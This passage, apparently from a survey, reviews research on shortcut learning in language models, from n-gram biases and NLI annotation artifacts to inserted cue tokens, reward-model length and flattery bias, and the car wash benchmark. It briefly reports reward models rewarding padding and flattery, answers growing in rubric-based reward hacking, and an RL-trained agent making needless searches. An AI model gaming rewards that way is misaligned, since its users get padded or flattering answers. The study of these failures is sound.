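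Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data. They edited photographs from one class as little as possible to give them the averages and pairwise statistics of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited photographs to the class that had supplied the statistics, compared with 10% for guessing. The effect faded later in training. Because the researchers edited the photographs directly, the result is causal evidence that the networks relied on those statistics for a time.

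Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of these image statistics. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on meaningless text generated from 1-gram or 2-gram frequencies. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 of about 143,000, then rose until about step 1,000. It probably rose because the models had begun to predict patterns from real text that the artificial text lacked.

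The loss then fell again, apparently for a different reason. In the 12-billion-parameter model, late checkpoints predicted the artificial text better the further they got into each passage. The model seemed to infer the kind of text from the passage. A model can therefore match simple statistics closely through a fixed tendency early in training and by adapting to the text later.

N-grams cover only neighbouring words. To include more distant ones, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, generated imitations of a collection of simple children's stories. The imitations preserved interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, adjacent or not. A transformer trained to fill in missing words in the real stories stopped improving on the 3-token imitation after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-token imitation after about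 30,000, but was still improving on the 33-token imitation at step 100,000. A small GPT-style model trained to predict the next token showed the same order. The imitations may contain some unintended correlations because the researchers could only sample them approximately.

### Matching answers to counts

These studies examine predictions of ordinary text. Others test whether a model's answers to factual questions follow counts in its training data, but a correlation between the two is hard to interpret. In the country comparisons described earlier, the more frequently mentioned country would be the larger one in about 71% of pairs. A model that compared areas perfectly would agree with the frequency rule in those pairs without using it. Only the other 29% of pairs can show which method a model uses.

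Frequent names also appear in more documents than rare ones, with more facts and in more varied wording, so a model has more chances to learn the truth about those people. If it then answers more accurately about famous people, name counts will predict its accuracy even if it isn't using fame as a cue.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single simple transformation could turn a model's internal representation of any subject into the answer for a given relation, such as a musician's instrument. They scored each transformation by using it to change the model's answers, for instance to make it say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The scores correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with the counts for subjects alone (0.66) or answers alone (0.59).

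Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose checkpoints the researchers could examine, it made no difference how early in training this happened. A strong association between "France" and "Paris" is correct knowledge, and would lead to a shortcut only if the model named the most closely associated city regardless of the question. It might then give Sydney as the capital of Australia.

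Frequent joint mentions are not always necessary either. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The simple transformation worked poorly for this relation, and Merullo and colleagues do not know how the model recalled these facts.

### The same fact in two orders

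*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) removed one confound by asking about the same fact in two ways. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Unlike in the usual paired test, where the answer should change, the correct answer here is the same for both statements.

The researchers counted names in Dolma and chose pairs in which at least one name appeared 100,000 times or more. They grouped the pairs by how often the rarer name appeared, then asked OLMo2-32B whether each pair was married:

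| Mentions of the rarer name | Accepted with the famous name first | Accepted with the rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Over 100,000 | 66.6% | 67.3% |

In the last row, both names are frequent, so the order is arbitrary and the difference was not statistically significant. Siblings and twinned towns showed a similar pattern. For places that border each other, the difference was small and often not significant.

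Both versions state the same fact, so differences between facts cannot explain these gaps. But all the marriages were real, so "yes" was always the right answer. The model may have learned the fact better in one direction, or it may be more likely to answer "yes" when a question begins with a famous name. Adding false marriages to the test would help separate these explanations. He and colleagues conjecture that famous people tend to come first in the training text because they are more often the subjects of sentences, but they did not count word orders to check.

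### Verb tense and the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied a case where the association and the stated facts can come apart. They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The first year after which the past tense is no longer more likely is the model's implied current year. In 13 models without fine-tuning, it differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

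OLMo2's pretraining has two stages with different text, so the researchers could check whether the implied year followed the counts. They calculated it from how often each tense followed the exact phrase, and from how often each year and tense appeared in the same sentence:

| Source of the implied year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
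| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

All four moved later with the new text. But when asked directly for the current year, the pretrained models gave varying answers, mostly well before 2023. They consistently answered 2023 only after fine-tuning.

The researchers then told a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-1B that the current year was some other year between 1900 and 2250. The year it stated matched the one it was given in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Many larger and newer models had the same problem. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it was given, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 53.3% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested.

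This is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation with counts, because the prompt changed the relevant fact and the verbs mostly did not change to match. Putting "was" after any year before about 2022 works well on text like the training data. But if a user says that it is 1988 and wants the whole text written from that date, "In 2005 there was" is wrong.

Tests of OLMo2-7B's internal representations support this interpretation. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced part of the model's representation of the year in the prompt with the corresponding part for another year, and the verb tense changed to match the new year. They found no consistent mechanism behind the year the model stated, and no sign that the stated year and verb tense shared a mechanism.

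### Learning that departs from the counts

Other models have moved beyond the counts as training continued. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children that included descriptions of the scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for scenes and one for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in a scene corresponds to "book" in speech. The researchers measured how much better the models predicted "book" after "I love this" when the scene mentioned a book instead of, say, a toy.

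They repeated this for 100 nouns and checked how well the benefit matched the number of training passages containing both tokens. In transformers and Mamba-2, the match improved quickly and then declined, while the benefit kept growing. In LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, the match kept improving but the benefit hardly grew. Transformers trained on conversations about real images showed the same rise and decline in the match.

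A weaker match with counts does not prove that a model has stopped relying on co-occurrence. Once the model has seen every noun often enough, further examples may make little difference, so the counts would no longer distinguish the nouns. Wu and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence in a second experiment. They identified attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, that linked the scene word to the place where the model had to predict its spoken form. Disabling these heads raised the average loss on the spoken word from 4.77 to 5.62, while disabling the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

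The models therefore used the contents of the current scene, not just word frequency. But they could learn which tokens belonged together only if those tokens appeared together in the training text. Co-occurrence can lead a model to a shortcut, but it can also provide evidence for a better rule.

### Whether the bias lies in the data

The order in which models learn n-grams looks like a preference for simplicity. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the alternative possibility that networks just learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple.

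Frequency alone could explain why models learn short n-grams before longer ones. A short sequence is always at least as common as any longer one that contains it, since every "glass of milk" contains an "of milk". Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in three architectures, which makes an explanation specific to transformers unlikely. But all their models learned from English text by gradient descent, so either the text or the learning method could be responsible.

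Artificial data can separate the two. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on a simple cue that was sometimes wrong, even though the complex cues were always right. Frequency cannot explain that result, so at least some of the bias lies in the learner. Language models' early preference for frequent names, by contrast, depended heavily on the data. In the experiments on comparing countries, evening out how often the training text mentioned each country almost eliminated that preference.

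## Experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Data sets for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are far smaller than a web corpus, and their writers often follow a single set of instructions, so the data can contain regularities that ordinary text lacks. Researchers can also edit these data sets with little effort, which makes controlled experiments much easier than in pretraining.

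### Guessing the label from one sentence

To build SNLI, an inference data set of sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second one for each of three labels: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that can't be. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. Although it couldn't compare the two sentences, it chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34%. On MNLI, a later data set with more varied sources, the classifier was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the most common label.

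The workers who wrote the sentences had also used shortcuts. To contradict a sentence, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write a sentence that must be true, they made the original vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For sentences that might be true, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs that the second sentence was true.

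Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading inference models of the time. The best one scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the remaining pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the gap is only a rough measure of reliance on these cues. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", for example, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

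Replacing the crowd workers with language models does little to remove the shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that a classifier could still guess labels from the second sentence alone when language models wrote the data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share writing habits.

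### Word overlap

Word overlap between the two sentences is another cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the test set mentioned earlier, to catch models that judge that a second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. That rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS contains 30,000 pairs with complete overlap, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. Four models trained on MNLI, including the pretrained model BERT, were almost always right where the rule works. Where it fails, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did equally well on both halves.

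MNLI contains few examples that would train a model out of the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation.

BERT got every pair wrong in which the subject and object were swapped. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it probably had not learned to apply this ability to inference. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well. But the added pairs could also create a new shortcut. In one version, they included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence, but none that did. BERT then got every passive pair wrong in which the first sentence did imply the second.

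### How far pretraining protects

Pretrained models did better on HANS than models trained only on inference data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), a BERT network without pretraining scored 49.9%, ordinary BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

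The pretrained models learned to rely less on the overlap cue from a small group of training pairs that the other models failed to use. Tu and colleagues tested this by removing the training pairs that had high overlap but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. After they removed these pairs, which made up 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining alone had therefore not taught most of these models enough grammar to ignore the cue. The researchers counted only 727 pairs among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs that closely resembled the difficult pairs in HANS.

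Some minority groups are harder to learn from. In PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the difficult pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training data had 247 pairs of this kind, and no pretrained model scored above 43%. Even with nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs to train on, the models struggled to reach 90%, whereas they soon reached 100% on HANS when trained on it directly.

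Fine-tuning for longer also made BERT rely less on the shortcut. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed this later improvement.

Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, found that after ordinary fine-tuning, a three-billion-parameter T5 model scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS. They raised these scores to 84.5% and 65.1% by blending the model's internal representations of majority examples with those of minority examples that had the same label.

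### Sentence patterns and subjects

Developers often build instruction-tuning data from templates, inserting different content into the same sentence. A model might then associate a template's grammar with the subject it usually concerns. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, using OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They define a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the same pattern as "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" but a different one from "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

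They fine-tuned the models on 21,606 synthetic examples made from facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, and the wording was deliberately vague. A place, for instance, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The models then had to complete five versions of such sentences. In this table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy with the subject's usual pattern, and the second is the accuracy with a pattern from another subject:

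| Version of the sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Key word replaced by its opposite | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

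With the usual pattern, reversing the meaning of a key word made almost no difference. Using another subject's pattern lowered the models' scores by 37 to 54 percentage points in the first three versions, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would have done well with either pattern.

The models seem to have needed fairly sensible wording as well as the usual grammatical pattern to answer correctly. The row for random words shows that they got at most 24% of those sentences right, even with the usual pattern.

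The pattern was also unusually important because the wording was vague. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could end with France, Europe or Victor Hugo, and apart from the name "Paris", only the pattern indicated which kind of answer was correct in the training data. The experiment shows that models readily learn to link a pattern with a kind of answer, but not that they would follow the pattern over an explicit question.

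Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in released models, using templates from an instruction-tuning collection called FlanV2. They did not know which templates each example had appeared with in training, so they inferred it. If a model answered an example correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted that template as familiar for that example, and otherwise as unfamiliar. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. The results on two tasks were mixed:

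| Model | Sentiment, familiar / unfamiliar | Inference, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

This is weak evidence of a shortcut. The "unfamiliar" templates are the ones on which the model had already failed, and a model that fails on a question will often fail again when a few words change. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these data. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models.

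### A single inserted cue

Even one token can determine a fine-tuned model's answer. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They inserted a date at a random position in every training text of one class and in none of the other. When they then inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had dates in training. When they put the dates in the other class's training texts instead, the model assigned 24,488 test texts to that class.

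A date that appears with only one class perfectly predicts that class in the training data, so the models unsurprisingly used it. It is more important that one token could outweigh the rest of a text the model could otherwise classify. Mateos Salles and colleagues found the same vulnerability in models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Training more added weights made the models rely more on a single token, but generally made them more robust when the inserted tokens equalled 10% of a text's length.

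*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar experiment, with negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama 3.2 1B classified 93.2% of ordinary test sentences correctly when no training sentences were altered, but only 49.0% when 99% of them had the cue. A model that judged by case alone would score about the same, because ordinary sentences are mostly in lower case and it would call nearly all of them positive. The 49.0% result comes from a single run, and another run with 10,000 training examples gave 69.6%.

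Singh also tried putting "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. After this training, a second model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 84.2% on ordinary sentences, compared with 60.2% after training with capitals. Singh attributes the difference to how closely the model's internal representations of the cue and the sentiment align. There may also be a simpler reason. Ordinary sentences have no speaker label, so the model can't use that shortcut and has to rely on the words, but they do have upper- or lower-case letters, so a model trained with capitals can still use case as a cue.

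### Three methods of post-training

Developers can fine-tune a model to imitate good answers, or train it on both good and bad answers with methods such as DPO and KTO. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In some data sets, the good answers contained an irrelevant cue, such as a date or the word "number". In others, the good answers covered an unusually narrow range, such as maths answers from 1 to 5. The researchers applied each of nine such manipulations to either 10% or 90% of the training examples, which gave 162 fine-tuned models.

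Raising the share of examples with the cue to 90% often reduced accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or improved it slightly. Imitation worked better for most of the questions about documents. DPO and KTO worked better for maths, but they were already ahead when only 10% of the examples had the cue, so their lead may have little to do with resisting shortcuts. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because an answer that includes a needless date can still be correct.

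### Answer length in preference training

To train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. If it gives the two answers scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that it assigns to the first being the better one is

1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, so any property more common among chosen answers can become a cue. Length is one example, since longer answers are chosen disproportionately often, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so length can be fair evidence of quality, but it becomes a shortcut when the model rewards padding.

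In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one property. They used a language model to make answers wordier without adding much substance, and the tested models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five properties, the tested models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

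Some of these preferences may have come from the training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on these data scored jargon so highly that their rankings differed from those of human raters on more than half of the test pairs. Training may therefore have amplified a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Human raters in the experiment also liked lists, so the models' preference for them was mostly not a mistake. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one, overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

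Trying to remove a length preference can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. The correct answers came in a short version, averaging 171 words, and a padded one, averaging 477. An older model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, were more likely to choose the shorter, incorrect answer when the correct one was padded.

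Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated padded answers from short ones. Removing it reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on the short answers. The method worked less well for flattery, which a single direction did not capture.

Answers can also grow longer without a reward model of this kind. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from checklists of what an answer should contain. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and longer answers satisfied more checklist items. The longer answers may simply have been more complete, and the paper does not establish that the checklists caused the growth.

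### Agents that search without needing to

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent when to use a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual question began with a line naming a made-up web index as its source, while the maths problems had no such line. The line and the type of question therefore predicted the need for a search equally well, as position and shape did in the stars and moons.

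The researchers then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the line. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it searched in 40.1% of cases with the line and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On DeepMath, another set, the difference was 19.9 points. The agent could ignore what it found, so its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (83.0% with the line and 84.4% without), and a test that checked only the final answers would have missed the shortcut.

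In other runs, the researchers put a cue related to code, such as the first line of a Python script, before the maths problems. They then added it to factual questions to see whether the agent would run Python needlessly. It rarely did. The largest increase was 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points for an agent trained without the cue in the same test.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths problems. This explanation fits the training method, which samples eight attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above average. If attempts that use search succeed more often, the agent learns to search when it sees the cue. If running Python brings no such advantage, the agent doesn't develop a new habit that the cue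 could trigger.

The cue's meaning mattered too. When the code cues came before factual questions, they predicted the need for a search just as reliably but increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The agent presumably already associated a web index with searching before this training. If so, its earlier training made it more susceptible to this shortcut instead of protecting it.

The role of competence is less certain. Maths problems and factual questions differ in many ways, and no experiment tested whether the code cues would work once the agent had been trained to use Python well. All the results also come from one model, with one run per condition.

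The researchers also varied how often another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, appeared with each task. When 80% of the examples with this cue were factual questions, the instruction increased searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Penalising every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary cut needless searches to almost zero without reducing accuracy on the maths problems.

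### Finding cues automatically

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the cue or already suspected it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for unknown cues in text classifiers. Their method has three main steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains "never".
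2. A program runs the code on the data. It keeps the patterns that have a strong statistical link with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Another language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. If the edits lower the probability that the classifier gives to the linked label, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

The last step is needed because a classifier doesn't always use the correlations in its training data. On MNLI, the method found ten patterns, including word overlap, negation and long second sentences. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high for these pairs, but neither model relied on the pattern.

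On two sets of film reviews, the method found many words that correlated with sentiment, but the edits confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. An edit that keeps the sentiment will usually replace one word of praise with another, and a competent classifier should give the same answer.

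Their results also suggest that better pretraining protects against some cues and not others. RoBERTa relied on fewer inference shortcuts than BERT, and before any correction it scored 74.5% on HANS, about 22 points higher. But on CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as religious minorities are a spurious cue for toxicity, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower, at 55.7% compared with 59.0% for BERT.

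The first two steps also work on preference data. In one category of RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model used these patterns.

The method can find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which excludes most cues based on topic or style. In a check of 100 edited examples, six no longer had the right label. When a sentence contained several patterns, the edits usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one pattern.

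## Tests of released models: when a familiar pattern overrides the facts

Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a released model or see its training data. But they can test it on questions where a familiar pattern and the facts lead to different answers, and see which answer it gives.

### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict text, would do better when the right answer was a probable string of words, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The decoding method is the same whether or not the message makes sense.

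Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input given output) × P(output).

For a perfect decoder, the first factor would be zero for every message except the right one, so the second would not matter. An imperfect decoder leaves several candidates, and the second factor then favours the more common ones. Suppose the cipher text seems to fit the correct word six times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong word is 20 times as common in that position. The wrong word then has a probability of 20/26, or 77%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

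To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most probable sentences and 13% of the least probable. Some of its errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the message. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, its accuracy was 97% when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one.

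Guessing a sensible sentence fits the definition of a shortcut. It usually helps, because people rarely encipher nonsense, but it fails when the message is odd.

GPT-4 also did better on familiar versions of a task. It decoded text with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a method online forums use to hide spoilers, much more accurately than text shifted 2 places, which is no harder to decode but much rarer. In one example, it correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

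A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder examples. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

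Both models are now old, and later studies have followed up only parts of this work. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that describe a solution strategy, which improved decoding most at uncommon shifts. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave three small models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The letters contained no evidence for any shift, but each model consistently gave some shifts more often than others, and these shifts differed between models. Neither study compared probable and improbable messages on a current frontier model, so the size of that effect today is unknown.

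### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that provides access to many models, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered "drive" on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. The usual justification for a wrong answer was that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

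Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar argued for driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it repeated this argument but recommended walking every time. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the two answers, only 71.5% chose "drive".

The surrounding prompt can change whether a model answers correctly. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to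 be at the car wash.

### How distance affects the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the pull of the distance itself. They used seven models with public weights, which let them read the exact probability of each answer, and calculated the score

ln P(walk) − ln P(drive).

A positive score means the model favours walking. The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing a car and for buying coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the model's answer about the car wash depended only on needing the car there, the score would have the same negative value at every distance.

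In all seven models, however, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car lowered the whole curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model, but did not flatten it. Three of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | First tested distance favouring driving, coffee | First tested distance favouring driving, car wash |
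|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" when the goal was to get coffee, and still about 130 times when the goal was to wash the car. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the other models' curves. It was right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

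These scores describe a model's immediate answer. Li and colleagues did not let it write anything first, which can make a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for all six wordings of the question in this experiment, but it was right in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, which also required it to give its reasoning.

A sloping curve doesn't always lead to errors, either. A similar experiment varied the price of a cheaper business that did not offer the service the user needed. The price affected the scores, but five of six models made the right choice at every price.

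Li and colleagues also wrote a broader set of 500 everyday prompts and tested 14 models on them. For 19 of the scenarios, they made versions with a strong, medium and weak misleading cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

### Why one version of a question is not enough

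A model could get the car wash question right by always recommending driving. A paired test rules this out by adding a version in which the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the car can stay at home. Li and colleagues combine the two results into a measure called selectivity:

S = P(drive when the car is needed) − P(drive when it is not).

Here are two invented models:

| | Says "drive" when the car is needed | Says "drive" when it is not | Selectivity |
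|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Model A is right 90% of the time over both versions of the question. Model B is right only half the time because its answer doesn't depend on whether the car is needed, though it scores higher than model A on the original version alone.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 from 100 such pairs, covering many kinds of unstated requirement. The two versions usually differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, which reverses the right answer. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. These are the results for six of the ten models they tested in July 2026, with the raters for comparison. The middle columns show how often each chose the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving:

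| | Requirement applies | Requirement does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

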